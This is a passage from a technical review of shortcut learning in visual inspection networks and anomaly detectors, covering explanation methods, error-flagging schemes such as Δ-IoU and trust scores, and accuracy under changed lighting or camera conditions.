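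A deep network trained on the same photographs learned a different shortcut. Software had padded the images to make them square, and the padding around aeroplanes was usually plain blue. The network used this blue padding to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing the shortcut. They found it only with SpRAy, a program that groups similar heatmaps so that a person can examine a few groups instead of thousands of images.

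### An anomaly detector that depended on image grain

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, describe an industrial case. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025. It concerns D2Neighbors, an anomaly detector that compares a new image x with stored images of good parts, pixel by pixel. The distance to a stored image u is

‖x − u‖² = Σ (x_i − u_i)²

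and the anomaly score is roughly the distance to the nearest stored images. D2Neighbors is much simpler than a deep network, which makes the fault easier to follow.

The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × defects caught ÷ (2 × defects caught + misses + false alarms)

The evaluation covered only the five MVTec AD product categories in which D2Neighbors did well: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. The model had an average F1 of 0.92 and missed 4% of defects. That F1 is only slightly better than the 0.88 a machine would average by rejecting every part, because the test sets contain 403 defective parts and only 100 good ones.

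To find out what the score depended on, Kauffmann and colleagues extended LRP with a step that converts the image into spatial frequencies and back before it reaches the detector. This doesn't change the score, but it lets LRP divide it among frequencies as well as pixels. Low frequencies are gradual changes in brightness across the image, and high frequencies are changes from one pixel to the next, such as grain.

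The ordinary pixel heatmaps mostly marked the defects, with some importance scattered over the background. Splitting the heatmaps by frequency showed that the background importance came mostly from high-frequency details, such as the texture of the wood, the text on the capsules and the individual hairs of the toothbrushes. These details don't usually indicate a defect. The defects appeared mainly in the middle frequencies.

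If the detector depended on fine detail, removing that detail should change its output. The researchers tested this by changing only the routine that shrinks each photograph to 224 × 224 pixels. The original routine keeps one pixel for each position and discards its neighbours, which leaves the image grainy. The new one averages neighbouring pixels, which produces a smoother, better image. A factory could easily make this change in a software update.

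F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.80, almost entirely because the share of defects missed rose from 4% to 26%. Calculated from the averages, the share of rejected parts that were defective stayed at about 87% or 88%.

A better image can hide a defect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that grain adds 60 to the distance between a new image and a stored one, half of it from each image. Ordinary differences between good parts add 10, and a defect adds another 40. Good parts then score 70 and defective parts 110, so a threshold of 90 separates them. After the update, new images have no grain but the stored ones still do, so grain adds only 30. Good parts now score 40 and defective parts 80, so both fall below the threshold and pass inspection.

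In this example, lowering the threshold to 60 would solve the problem. Kauffmann and colleagues accept that such adjustments can work, but prefer to correct the detector, because otherwise engineers have to repeat the adjustment for every system that uses the detector.

F1 fell more on some products than on others. On wood, which has fine texture across the whole image, it fell from 0.93 to 0.67, while on pills it fell only from 0.92 to 0.91.

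The average F1 of PatchCore, a much more sophisticated detector, also fell, from 0.92 to 0.85, and its F1 on toothbrushes fell from 0.89 to 0.64. PatchCore compares image patches using features from a pretrained deep network, and its score depends only on the most unusual patch, so grain elsewhere should matter less. The researchers suggest that smoothing made thin, bent bristles too faint for the network's features to pick up. This explanation is a conjecture, because they did not split PatchCore's score by frequency.

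Their repair was to blur every image before it reaches the detector, with a filter that replaces each pixel with a weighted average of an 11 × 11 area, and to build the detector again from blurred images. Stored and new images then both lack fine detail, so the resizing routine hardly matters:

| Detector | F1, original resizing | F1, new resizing |
|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| D2Neighbors with blur | 0.94 | 0.93 |
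| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| PatchCore with blur | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Blurring improved both detectors even with the original resizing, so the fine detail had not been helping them, unlike the source tag, which did help the classifier on its test photographs. Kauffmann and colleagues blame the design of the detectors more than the data. A factory should be careful about copying the repair, because an 11 × 11 blur could erase a scratch one pixel wide. Engineers would need to measure recall again on their finest defects.

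### What the explanation added

The usual test on held-out images could not have found this fault, because those images go through the same resizing routine as the training images. The explanation suggested that the detector would fail if something removed fine detail, which the researchers could test before release. It also suggested the repair. But only the resizing experiment showed that the detector would fail, and how badly.

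Engineers could also have found the fault without an explanation. They could have run the test images through several resizing routines, or blurred them slightly, and compared the miss rates. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) mentions a more systematic method, removing one band of frequencies at a time and measuring how performance changes. These tests are easy to run, but somebody has to think of them. Compression, sharpening, exposure and the make of camera could matter as much as resizing, and an explanation can help engineers decide which to test.

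Networks can pick up traces of image processing that people can't see. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) assigned each ImageNet class its own JPEG compression setting and varied how often the training images followed it. Strengthening this link between class and compression made the network less accurate on ordinary test images but more accurate on test images with the same link. The network's internal features also contained more information about resizing and the make of camera, although the study had not linked either to the classes.

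A factory could create a similar link by accident if it photographed good parts on the line and defective ones with a different camera at a repair bench. The network might learn to tell the cameras apart and still score very well on a test set drawn from the same photographs.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Kauffmann and colleagues could find the resizing problem without suspecting it beforehand because they used a tool that separates frequencies. An engineer with only ordinary heatmaps may miss it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations can confirm a visible shortcut that the examiner already suspects, but are unreliable for finding an unknown one.

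Researchers trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and planted a shortcut (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in one class of each set. They then added the shortcut to images that the network had put in other classes. If the network switched to the class trained with the shortcut more than 85% of the time, they counted it as relying on the shortcut, and if it switched less than 10% of the time, they counted it as clean.

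The researchers then compared four heatmap methods with an ideal heatmap that marked only the shortcut, using structural similarity, where 1 means identical. On images with the tag, heatmaps from networks that relied on it scored between 0.47 and 0.88, so an examiner could see the tag marked. But the heatmaps also marked the tag when the network did not use it. On the dog photographs, the simplest gradient method scored 0.71 for the network that used the tag and 0.76 for the clean one, so an examiner would have suspected both. No method reliably revealed the blurred background.

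A heatmap can't mark the tag on images that don't contain it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that such heatmaps give no warning, but their figures are less clear. For three of the four methods, heatmaps from the two kinds of network had a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42, roughly what the researchers call weak. An engineer who could compare both networks might notice the difference, but in practice the engineer has only one.

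TCAV tests whether a chosen concept affects the output. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, with fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. It was less reliable at detecting the blur, even when they tested for it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings for classifiers that relied on one:

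| Explanation shown | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty classifiers. Without a warning, people with heatmaps or TCAV still rated faulty classifiers lower than clean ones (a median of 3 against 4), while people without explanations gave both a median of 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a factory that relied on that rating might well install a faulty classifier.

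Some shortcuts can't appear in a heatmap. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) points out that heatmaps can miss a dependence on an object's size or on the colours of the whole image, and can't highlight a feature that is absent. For example, if a network rejects parts because they lack a sticker that good parts happen to have, the heatmap can't mark the missing sticker.

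### Automated searches

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. Its method compares explanations from networks with and without a shortcut, so it is more useful for evaluating explanation methods than for checking the network in a factory that has only one. Later work tries to automate the search for shortcuts so that it depends less on what an examiner suspects.

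*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to find the cues that an image model relies on. The language model proposes a cue that the image model might use, generates or edits pictures with and without it, and compares the image model's scores. If the results don't fit the hypothesis, it revises the hypothesis and tests again, for up to ten rounds. It found that the YOLOv8 object detector's score for pedestrians depended partly on the presence of a crosswalk. That would be a serious weakness in a camera meant to stop a robot when a person approaches.

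The researchers tested the agent on 130 models with planted dependences. Its descriptions predicted the models' behaviour better than those of simpler agents, but the researchers report a detection rate only for ten further models, each with two planted cues. The agent found both cues in four cases out of five when a model needed them together, but in only one case out of five when either cue was enough, probably because it stopped after finding one. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, and current language models would probably do better. To use the agent, a factory would need an image generator that can produce realistic images of its parts and defects.

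In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) use a network's errors to find shortcuts. They tested their method on Waterbirds, a set of pictures where 95% of the training images show water birds over water and land birds over land. The method breaks the network's internal values down into recurring patterns, such as "feathers" or "sea". For each misclassified picture, it calculates which small change to those values would correct the output. When the network misclassifies a water bird, the picture already shows a water bird's body, so it probably lacks the water. If correcting such errors tends to add the sea pattern, and correcting errors where land birds were mistaken for water birds tends to remove it, the network is probably using the sea as a shortcut.

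On Waterbirds, the patterns that the method flagged had an average correlation of 0.39 with the background, against 0.15 for other combinations of pattern and background. On CelebA, a set of faces where the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender, the figures were 0.16 and 0.12, so the method barely detected the shortcut. The method also needs errors to analyse. The plain VGG16 made only 26 errors on the KolektorSDD2 test set, and a network whose test images all contain the shortcut may make almost none.

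Two studies of audio and time-series data report clearer detection rates, which may interest factories that monitor machines by sound or sensor readings. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers* (2026) planted five shortcuts, and the classifiers learned four. Its search clearly identified three of those four and described the other, the sound of wind, only as a continuous sound. *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) reports detecting 79% of planted shortcuts, and neither study's search raised a false alarm.

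These rates are encouraging, but the researchers planted the shortcuts themselves, and accidental ones may be harder to find. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still calls detecting them a significant challenge for interpretability methods. It is also not clear that any of these searches would have found the resizing fault. For example, an agent that edits the content of pictures might never change the software that shrinks them.

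### Removing a shortcut

Once engineers know the shortcut, they can sometimes remove it without retraining. Vitry and colleagues suppressed the flagged patterns while the network was running, which raised accuracy on its worst-performing group of images by up to 17.9 percentage points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA.

Changing the training images may be enough to reduce a network's sensitivity to traces of image processing. Stojnić and colleagues found that adding blurred training images made a network noticeably less sensitive to compression and resizing, but had little effect on its sensitivity to the camera. Combining blur with random colour changes and conversion to greyscale reduced both. This combination might not suit an inspection network that has to recognise burns by their colour.

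Bender and colleagues developed a method for shortcuts that nobody has identified beforehand, called counterfactual knowledge distillation. Suppose most cracked castings in the training set were also oily, and the network has learned to reject oil. The method then works as follows:

1. Software makes a small edit to a picture of a cracked casting so that the network changes its output to "good".
2. An inspector checks whether the edit removed the crack.
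3. If only the oil has gone, the edited picture joins the training set with the label "defective". If the crack has gone, its label is "good".
4. Engineers retrain the network and repeat the process.

The inspector needs to know about castings but not about machine learning, and the edits themselves show what the network was using.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared this method with four others, using small training sets and very strong shortcuts. Explanation-based methods generally did better than the rest, and counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. Bender helped to invent it, so a comparison by an unconnected group would be stronger evidence. The other four methods require information about which training images contain the shortcut. SpRAy can estimate this from heatmaps,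 but it worked poorly when the features were complex or the exceptions were very rare.

Delzer and Bender also found that rare exceptions make it hard to choose between repaired networks. If the factory has only five cracked castings without oil and the retrained network catches all five, the zero-failure rule shows that its miss rate on such castings could still be as high as 45%. Where the cue is physical, the factory can get more examples without an image generator by wiping the oil off cracked castings and photographing them again. Comparing the network's outputs before and after cleaning directly tests whether it depends on oil. Engineers can also train the network on the new pictures, as long as they keep enough of the castings out of training to test the repaired network.

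## Using explanations to flag single predictions as doubtful

Even a network without shortcuts makes some mistakes, and a factory needs to know which outputs to check. Low confidence is one warning sign, but in the KolektorSDD2 test it flagged only 2 of the plain VGG16's 19 misses. Dong and colleagues looked for the others by comparing heatmaps, reasoning that a network's internal features may respond to a scratch even when its final output is "good".

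### How Δ-IoU works

Their method, Δ-IoU, checks only the parts that the network passes. It measures how well two heatmaps agree by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover. The steps are:

1. Compute two Grad-CAM heatmaps, one for "defective" and one for "good".
2. Compute one FullGrad heatmap, which marks everything except the background and looks nearly the same for both classes.
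3. Turn each heatmap into a region with a clear edge. Otsu's method does this by finding the cut-off that best separates a heatmap's high values from its low ones.
4. Calculate ΔIoU = IoU("defective" region, FullGrad region) − IoU("good" region, FullGrad region).
5. Refer the part to an inspector if ΔIoU is above 0.2.

Suppose the network passes a part with a faint scratch, and each heatmap has 100 cells. FullGrad marks 10 cells around the scratch. The "defective" region has 12 cells and shares 8 of them with FullGrad, so its IoU with FullGrad is 8 ÷ 14, or 0.57. The "good" region has 60 cells, mostly elsewhere, and shares only 2, so its IoU is 2 ÷ 68, or 0.03. The difference, ΔIoU, is 0.54, so the part goes to an inspector.

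A sound part has no scratch to mark, so FullGrad's region spreads over 40 cells of ordinary surface. That region shares 3 cells with a 10-cell "defective" region (an IoU of 0.06) and 25 cells with a 50-cell "good" region (an IoU of 0.38). ΔIoU is 0.06 − 0.38 = −0.32, so the part passes.

This comparison ignores how strong the evidence is. Otsu's method finds a region even in a very weak heatmap, so a trace of a scratch can count as evidence although it was too weak to change the output. Harmless marks on good parts can count for the same reason. Dong and colleagues found that many of the good parts they flagged had features resembling real defects.

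The method also needs Grad-CAM to produce different heatmaps for the two classes. According to *CASE* (2025), heatmap methods such as Grad-CAM often produce nearly identical heatmaps for different classes. Jia and colleagues found that Grad-CAM marked almost the same place for every class when they applied it to a wafer network. If the two regions are identical, ΔIoU is 0 and the method flags nothing.

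### Nudging the image towards a defect

Some missed defects leave too faint a trace for the plain method. For these, Dong and colleagues first change the image slightly in the direction that raises the network's defect score fastest:

new image = old image + 0.01 × gradient of the defect score

One method alters the image twice to raise its defect score, then computes the heatmaps from the altered image. Attackers use the same technique to fool networks, but here it is meant to make a faint defect stand out. It also raises the defect score of good parts, so more of them look doubtful.

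### Misses caught and parts referred

The table shows the results on KolektorSDD2. The plain VGG16 passed 906 parts, including 19 defective ones, and the version with attention passed 895, including 14 defective ones. The last column gives the number of misses an inspector would expect to find in a random sample of the same size.

| Network and method | Parts referred | Misses among them | Share that were misses | Expected at random |
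|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, confidence below 0.95 | 15 | 2 | 13.3% | 0.3 |
| VGG16, Δ-IoU | 74 | 10 | 13.5% | 1.6 |
| VGG16, Δ-IoU with nudge | 485 | 17 | 3.5% | 10.2 |
| With attention, Δ-IoU | 128 | 10 | 7.8% | 2.0 |
| With attention, Δ-IoU with nudge | 645 | 14 | 2.2% | 10.1 |

On VGG16, plain Δ-IoU clearly did better than chance, catching more than six times as many misses as random referral would. At least eight of the ten misses it caught had passed the confidence threshold.

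Dong and colleagues most stress the result in the last row, where the method caught all 14 misses but also flagged 631 of the 881 good parts that the network had correctly passed. Referring 645 parts at random would catch about 10 of the 14 misses, and all 14 about 1% of the time, so the nudged score does carry some information.

The benefit of the nudge itself is less clear. Without it, the method caught 10 of the 14 misses by referring 128 parts. Picking another 517 of the remaining parts at random would match the review load with the nudge and catch 2.7 of the last four misses on average. It would catch all four about one time in five, so the nudge's advantage over adding random parts could easily be luck.

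The method caught all 14 defects that the network missed, but by the zero-failure rule it could still overlook up to 19% of such misses. On KolektorSDD, an older and smaller set of images from the same kind of part, the network missed only one defect. Δ-IoU caught it while flagging 21 of 105 good parts, but flagging the same share of parts at random would have caught it about one time in five.

The review load looks worse at realistic defect rates. If a line makes 10,000 parts a day, ten of them defective, and the error rates stay the same, plain Δ-IoU on VGG16 would refer about 716 parts a day and catch about 0.9 missed defects, or one per 790 reviews. With attention and the nudge, inspectors would review about 7,000 parts a day and find one missed defect per 5,500 reviews. By Chow's rule, the second method is worthwhile only if a missed defect costs more than 5,500 reviews, even if the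 inspectors recognise every defect.

The published accuracy figures do not account for this load. Dong and colleagues report that Δ-IoU raised VGG16's accuracy from 97.4% to 98.3%, but they calculated the second figure after removing the 74 flagged parts. If flagged parts count as rejected, accuracy falls to 92.0%. They report 96.4% for the network with attention and the nudge, but that figure covers only 359 of the 1,004 test parts. Counting the flagged parts as rejected lowers it to 35.9%.

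The test images also came from the same collections as the training images. The lamp, camera and material stayed the same throughout the study, so the results apply only to steady conditions.

### Whether Δ-IoU is better than confidence

Dong and colleagues conclude from the first two rows of the table that confidence can't serve as an effective warning. But they compared the two scores at very different review loads. The confidence threshold referred 15 parts, two of them misses, and Δ-IoU referred 74, ten of them misses, so the share of misses was almost the same. If the factory had raised the confidence threshold until it also referred 74 parts, it would have caught more misses, and it would have matched Δ-IoU if eight of the additional 59 parts were misses.

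Confidence might not have kept the share of misses that high if it had been used to refer 74 parts. When a score orders parts well, the share of misses among the referred parts falls as the factory refers more of them, so keeping that share at 13.5% over 74 parts is harder than reaching it over 15. This is only a weak reason to expect Δ-IoU to do better. Two misses in 15 parts is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 2% to 40%. A confidence of 0.95 is also not very high for a network that is right on 97% of parts, and many of the misses above that threshold may have had lower confidence than most good parts.

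To compare the two scores fairly, engineers could refer the 74 passed parts with the lowest confidence and count the misses among them. They could then repeat this for every number of referred parts and plot how many misses they catch with each score. They should choose the cut-off for Δ-IoU on separate images. Dong and colleagues state that the cut-off can vary over a fairly broad range, but report results only for 0.2. Engineers should also train the network several times, because with only 19 misses, a difference of two or three between the methods could be due to chance.

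A factory also needs to check whether Δ-IoU and confidence together catch more misses than confidence alone at the same load. The confidence score requires no extra computation, but the two Grad-CAM heatmaps for Δ-IoU require at least two backward passes for every passed part, and each nudge requires another.

### Earlier error detectors

Dong and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first criterion for determining when a model's output may be wrong. That is not correct, and the confidence threshold they use as a baseline is itself an earlier one. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested how well softmax confidence separates a network's right outputs from its wrong ones:

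| Test images | Error rate | Average confidence when wrong | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.7% | 86% | 97% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 5.0% | 80% | 93% | 43% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 20.7% | 66% | 87% | 62% |

The networks were often confident when wrong, but usually less confident than when right, and that difference is enough to rank the outputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel used AUROC because it doesn't depend on a single threshold and so avoids the problem in the Δ-IoU comparison. They added average precision because AUROC can look too good when errors are rare. On the digits, AUROC was 97% but average precision was only 48%. A factory whose network gets one part in several thousand wrong should expect much lower precision at the same AUROC.

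**Trust scores.** Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed checking each output against labelled examples. For each class, their method first discards the training examples that lie furthest from their neighbours, since these may be outliers or wrongly labelled. It then measures two distances for the new image:

trust score = distance to the nearest example of any other class ÷ distance to the nearest example of the predicted class

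If the network passes a part that is 4 away from the nearest good example and 3 away from the nearest defective one, the trust score is 3/4, or 0.75. The part looks more like a known defect than a good part, so the factory should check it. If the distances were 4 and 12, the score would be 12/4, or 3, and the output would look safe. Engineers can measure distance between the images or between the network's internal features.

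Jiang and colleagues compared their trust score with confidence at equal percentiles, so that both flagged the same number of examples. On small data sets with few features, the trust score was consistently better at finding errors. On images it brought little or no improvement, and they describe the result on CIFAR-100 as essentially negative. The advantage also shrank as the classifier became more accurate. The trust score did worse in later tests on larger networks. In Shin and Kim's 385 comparisons on altered or unusual photographs, its AUROC equalled or exceeded that of confidence only 17 times, and in the worst case it was 13 percentage points lower.

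Jiang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions and with enough data, a very low trust score means that the classifier probably disagrees with the best possible classifier. The score therefore gives no warning when a scratch is so faint that even the best classifier would pass the part. It may also miss a new type of defect, which may lie far from every stored defect and so get a high score.

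**Attribution-based confidence.** In 2019 Jha, Raj and colleagues, in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, used an explanation to test a single output. Their method needs the trained network but none of its training data:

1. Compute the importance of each pixel to the output, for example with integrated gradients.
2. Make many altered copies of the image by resetting pixels to a baseline such as black. The probability of resetting a pixel is proportional to its importance divided by its brightness, which approximates how sensitive the output is to that pixel.
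3. Run the network on the copies. The confidence is the share of copies for which the output stays the same.

An explanation can flag a prediction as doubtful by showing that it depends on only a few pixels, which suggests that it is fragile. In one example, a sticker designed to fool the network changed its label for a photograph of a sailing boat to "banana". Hiding the most important 4% of the altered image often removed that label, but hiding the most important 4% of the original photograph did not change the correct label.

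Jha and colleagues tested the method mostly on images that attackers had altered or that were unlike the training data. For a network trained on handwritten digits, 70% of ordinary digits had a confidence above 0.85, but only 19% of pictures of clothing did. These tests don't show whether the method catches ordinary mistakes on familiar images, and in inspection it might even give correct predictions lower confidence than wrong ones. A correct rejection may depend on a scratch a few pixels wide, so hiding those pixels would change the output and the confidence would be low. When a network misses a scratch, most of the image supports "good", so hiding a few pixels may not change the output and the confidence would stay high.

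*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) considers how engineers could use this score in a safety argument. They would have to justify the assumption that the importance values are accurate, and would probably need a separate monitor for the surroundings.

### Other detectors that use explanations

Before Δ-IoU, researchers on self-driving cars had also used heatmaps to predict errors. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) trained a second network to predict the steering error of a driving network, so that the car could alert the driver when the error was likely to exceed five degrees. The second network predicted errors better from heatmaps than from camera images. A later system, ThirdEye, turns heatmaps into a suspicion score, for instance by averaging their pixels. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems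 using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) used ThirdEye for comparison and warned that computing heatmaps while driving takes considerable time. The same concern applies to a fast production line.

*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) is closer to Δ-IoU, since it also compares heatmaps by intersection over union. Its heatmaps are grids of concepts rather than pictures. For a photograph of a truck, each cell records which of two concepts, such as "metallic" and "ears", better matches the network's internal features. Engineers prepare one typical grid from images correctly classified as trucks and another from images misclassified as trucks. When the network classifies a new image as a truck, the system flags the output if the image's grid overlaps more with the second typical grid than with the first.

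The same study used concepts to locate faults inside a network. It attributed 61 of 145 errors to the layers that extract features and the other 84 to the final layer, which turns features into a label. Knowing where a fault lies could help engineers decide what to retrain, and a confidence score does not provide this information.

Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025), in *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, measured how much concepts improve error detection. They used CLIP, which matches images with text, and gave each class a list of concepts, such as "humps on back" for a camel. For each photograph, they ranked the concepts from all classes by how well each one matched. The prediction got a high score if the best matches all belonged to the predicted class, and a low score if they came from several classes.

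The gains over confidence were small. On ImageNet, with the larger set of concepts and a vision transformer, the method's AUROC was 80.9%, compared with 80.8% for confidence calculated from the same concepts. At a threshold that accepted 95% of correct outputs, the best version of the method still accepted 69% of wrong ones, compared with 71% for confidence. On CIFAR-10, the method's AUROC was slightly lower than that of confidence, but it accepted fewer wrong outputs at that threshold. Its main benefit may be that each warning comes with an explanation, so an inspector can see which features conflicted.

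### Detectors that use internal features

Some detectors examine the network's internal values directly instead of using a heatmap. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) analyses how those values change from layer to layer. It reports an AUROC of 79.0 ± 25.3% over three training runs, against 50% to 55% for existing methods. AUROC can't exceed 100%, so if 25.3 is a standard deviation, at least one run must have scored about 51% or less. A factory that trained this detector once could therefore get one that is no better than guessing.

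Shin and Kim's detector, CANARY, is much steadier. It combines confidence with a measure of how unusual an image's features are for the predicted class. For one vision transformer, the average AUROC on altered and unusual photographs rose from 85.4% to 85.5%. For EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network whose confidence was a poorer guide, it rose from 83.2% to 84.1%. Engineers can estimate the gain beforehand by measuring how well confidence detects errors on ordinary images. The extra computation takes about 50 microseconds per image.

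CANARY can't detect an error if the image's features are typical of the wrong class. In inspection, this could happen when a defect is so faint that the network's features for the part look just like those of a good part. Δ-IoU would probably miss the defect too, because a defect that doesn't affect the features won't show up in the heatmaps.

### Whether heatmaps add anything to confidence

None of these studies compares Δ-IoU with confidence at equal review loads, but a large medical study makes that kind of comparison for another heatmap score. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then tested both at that hospital, a second American hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about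 whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, such as fluid around the lungs.

The score is the share of a heatmap's importance that falls on the chest, divided by the share of the image the chest occupies. If 75% of the importance falls on a chest that fills half the image, the score is 1.5. A low score would suggest that the network relied on something irrelevant, such as a label at the edge of the image.

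The score hardly distinguished false alarms from correct findings. For the convolutional network at the training hospital, its AUROC was 48.4%, no better than guessing, while the AUROC for confidence was 64.6%. In Hanoi the figures were 61.8% and 68.5%. Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm rests on strong evidence for the finding. This evidence lies in the chest, as it does for a correct finding, so the heatmap looks just as plausible. The same could happen on a production line if a network rejects a casting because of an oil stain on its surface.

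A Grad-CAM heatmap is not an independent check on a network's confidence. In networks that average their last feature maps and then apply one linear layer, Grad-CAM computes a map of values and then removes the negative ones. Before that removal, their sum is proportional to the class score minus a constant. The heatmap therefore shows where the evidence that produced the score lies. This exact relation doesn't apply to the standard VGG16, which has a different design after its last feature maps.

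Adding the heatmap score to a confidence-based detector tuned at the training hospital never improved AUROC by more than about one percentage point, even at the upper end of the margin of error. For the convolutional network in Hanoi, it lowered AUROC by 2.3 points. At the training hospital, heatmaps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at a given level of confidence, but in Hanoi they were associated with fewer, so the tuned detector used the heatmap score in the wrong direction.

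Δ-IoU showed more promise for detecting missed findings. When the convolutional network missed a finding, its heatmap for that finding was usually more concentrated on the chest than when the finding was absent. A detector that treated concentrated heatmaps as a warning would have had an AUROC of 64.9% at the training hospital and 77.9% in Hanoi. This fits the idea that a missed defect leaves a trace too weak to change the output. Confidence already captured most of that information, because a narrowly missed finding also has a score close to the threshold.

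Even so, the heatmaps helped in some cases when Chapagai and colleagues retuned the combined detector with labelled cases from each site. The detector's AUROC for missed findings rose by 3.0 points for the convolutional network and 5.2 for the transformer at the second American hospital, and by 2.4 for the convolutional network in Hanoi. A factory would need its own collection of known misses to do the same, and the researchers think such cases are better used to retune thresholds and confidence scores.

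Chapagai and colleagues tested a score based on whether a single heatmap falls in a sensible place. Δ-IoU compares several heatmaps, so their study does not refute it. They suggest that disagreement between explanation methods might behave differently from the score they tested.

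## How much accuracy falls when production conditions change

The X-ray study tested the same networks at new hospitals. In a factory, the equivalent of a new hospital is a new lamp, a moved camera or a different batch of material. Researchers have built image sets to measure the effect of such changes, and have mostly used them to test anomaly detectors.

### How PatchCore scores a part

PatchCore, which Karsten Roth and colleagues introduced in 2022, compares each new part with a stored memory of good ones:

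1. A pretrained network, the encoder, turns each small patch of an image into a feature vector, a long list of numbers that describes the patch.
2. Engineers run the encoder on photographs of good parts and store the vectors. PatchCore keeps a representative subset to save time.
3. For each patch of a new part, the detector finds the distance to the most similar stored vector.
4. The part's anomaly score is essentially the largest of these distances.

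If z is the vector of a new patch and m stands for any stored vector, then

patch score = smallest ‖z − m‖ over all stored m

The memory can be large. In *ShiftSplit-AD*, Muhamath (2026) built a similar detector from 521 photographs of 256 patches each, which gave 133,376 vectors of 384 numbers each.

A large distance shows that a patch is unusual but not why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good patch normally lies about 1 from its nearest stored vector, a scratch moves it by 5, and the threshold is 3. If a new lamp moves every patch by 4, good parts score about 4 and the detector rejects all of them. If the lamp and the scratch move the vector at right angles to each other, scratched parts score √(4² + 5²), or about 6.4. They still rank above the good parts, so AUROC stays at 100% even though the detector now rejects every part at its old threshold. AUROC falls only when the lamp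 affects some good parts more than a scratch would, for instance because they are shinier.

Muhamath's tests on photographs of bottles show both effects. Adding random noise to the images of good bottles reduced AUROC to 74.2%. A threshold that had flagged 5% of the good bottles in clean images flagged all of them in noisy images. The AUROC figures below therefore probably understate how much accuracy would fall on a production line that kept its old threshold.

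### Comparisons between benchmarks

Two public image sets include deliberate changes in conditions. AeBAD-S has 521 training images, all of good aero-engine blades, and 1,639 test images in four groups: unchanged conditions, a new background, new lighting and a new camera angle. MVTec AD 2, a harder successor to MVTec AD, has eight products, such as cans, fabric and walnuts, each photographed under at least four kinds of lighting.

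*SPARC* (Han, Chu and colleagues, 2026) quotes two comparisons from earlier work. PatchCore had an AUROC of 99.1% on MVTec AD but 71.0% on AeBAD-S. Its localisation score was 92.7% on MVTec AD but 53.8% on MVTec AD 2. This score is the average share of each defect that the detector marks, over all thresholds at which it wrongly marks no more than 30% of sound pixels. Marking pixels at random would score 15%.

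These gaps overstate the effect of changed conditions, as Han and colleagues acknowledge, because the products, defects and image formats also differ. A hairline crack in a blade could be harder to find than a broken bottle, whatever the lighting. Isolating the effect of conditions requires comparing results within a single benchmark.

### Comparisons within a benchmark

The table gives AUROC for each group of AeBAD-S images. The first three rows come from Han and colleagues. The last row comes from *NFAD* (Cao, Nghiem and colleagues, 2026) and is for the detector of the same name, which is designed to withstand changes in production conditions.

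| Detector | Unchanged | New background | New lighting | New camera angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 67.4% | 70.5% | 64.6% | 53.8% |
| AnomalyDINO | 75.9% | 68.3% | 75.3% | 67.2% |
| SubspaceAD | 91.3% | 74.4% | 53.2% | 75.6% |
| NFAD | 90.6% | 95.6% | 91.7% | 86.0% |

Even under unchanged conditions, PatchCore scored about 30 points below its MVTec AD result. New lighting lowered its score by another 3 points, and a new camera angle lowered it by 14. SubspaceAD was the best of the four detectors under unchanged conditions but lost far more accuracy, falling almost to chance under new lighting. High accuracy in steady conditions therefore did not indicate that a detector would stay accurate when the lighting changed.

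The groups probably differ in difficulty too, since PatchCore and NFAD both did better with the new background than the old one. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but SubspaceAD's 38-point drop is too large to explain this way.

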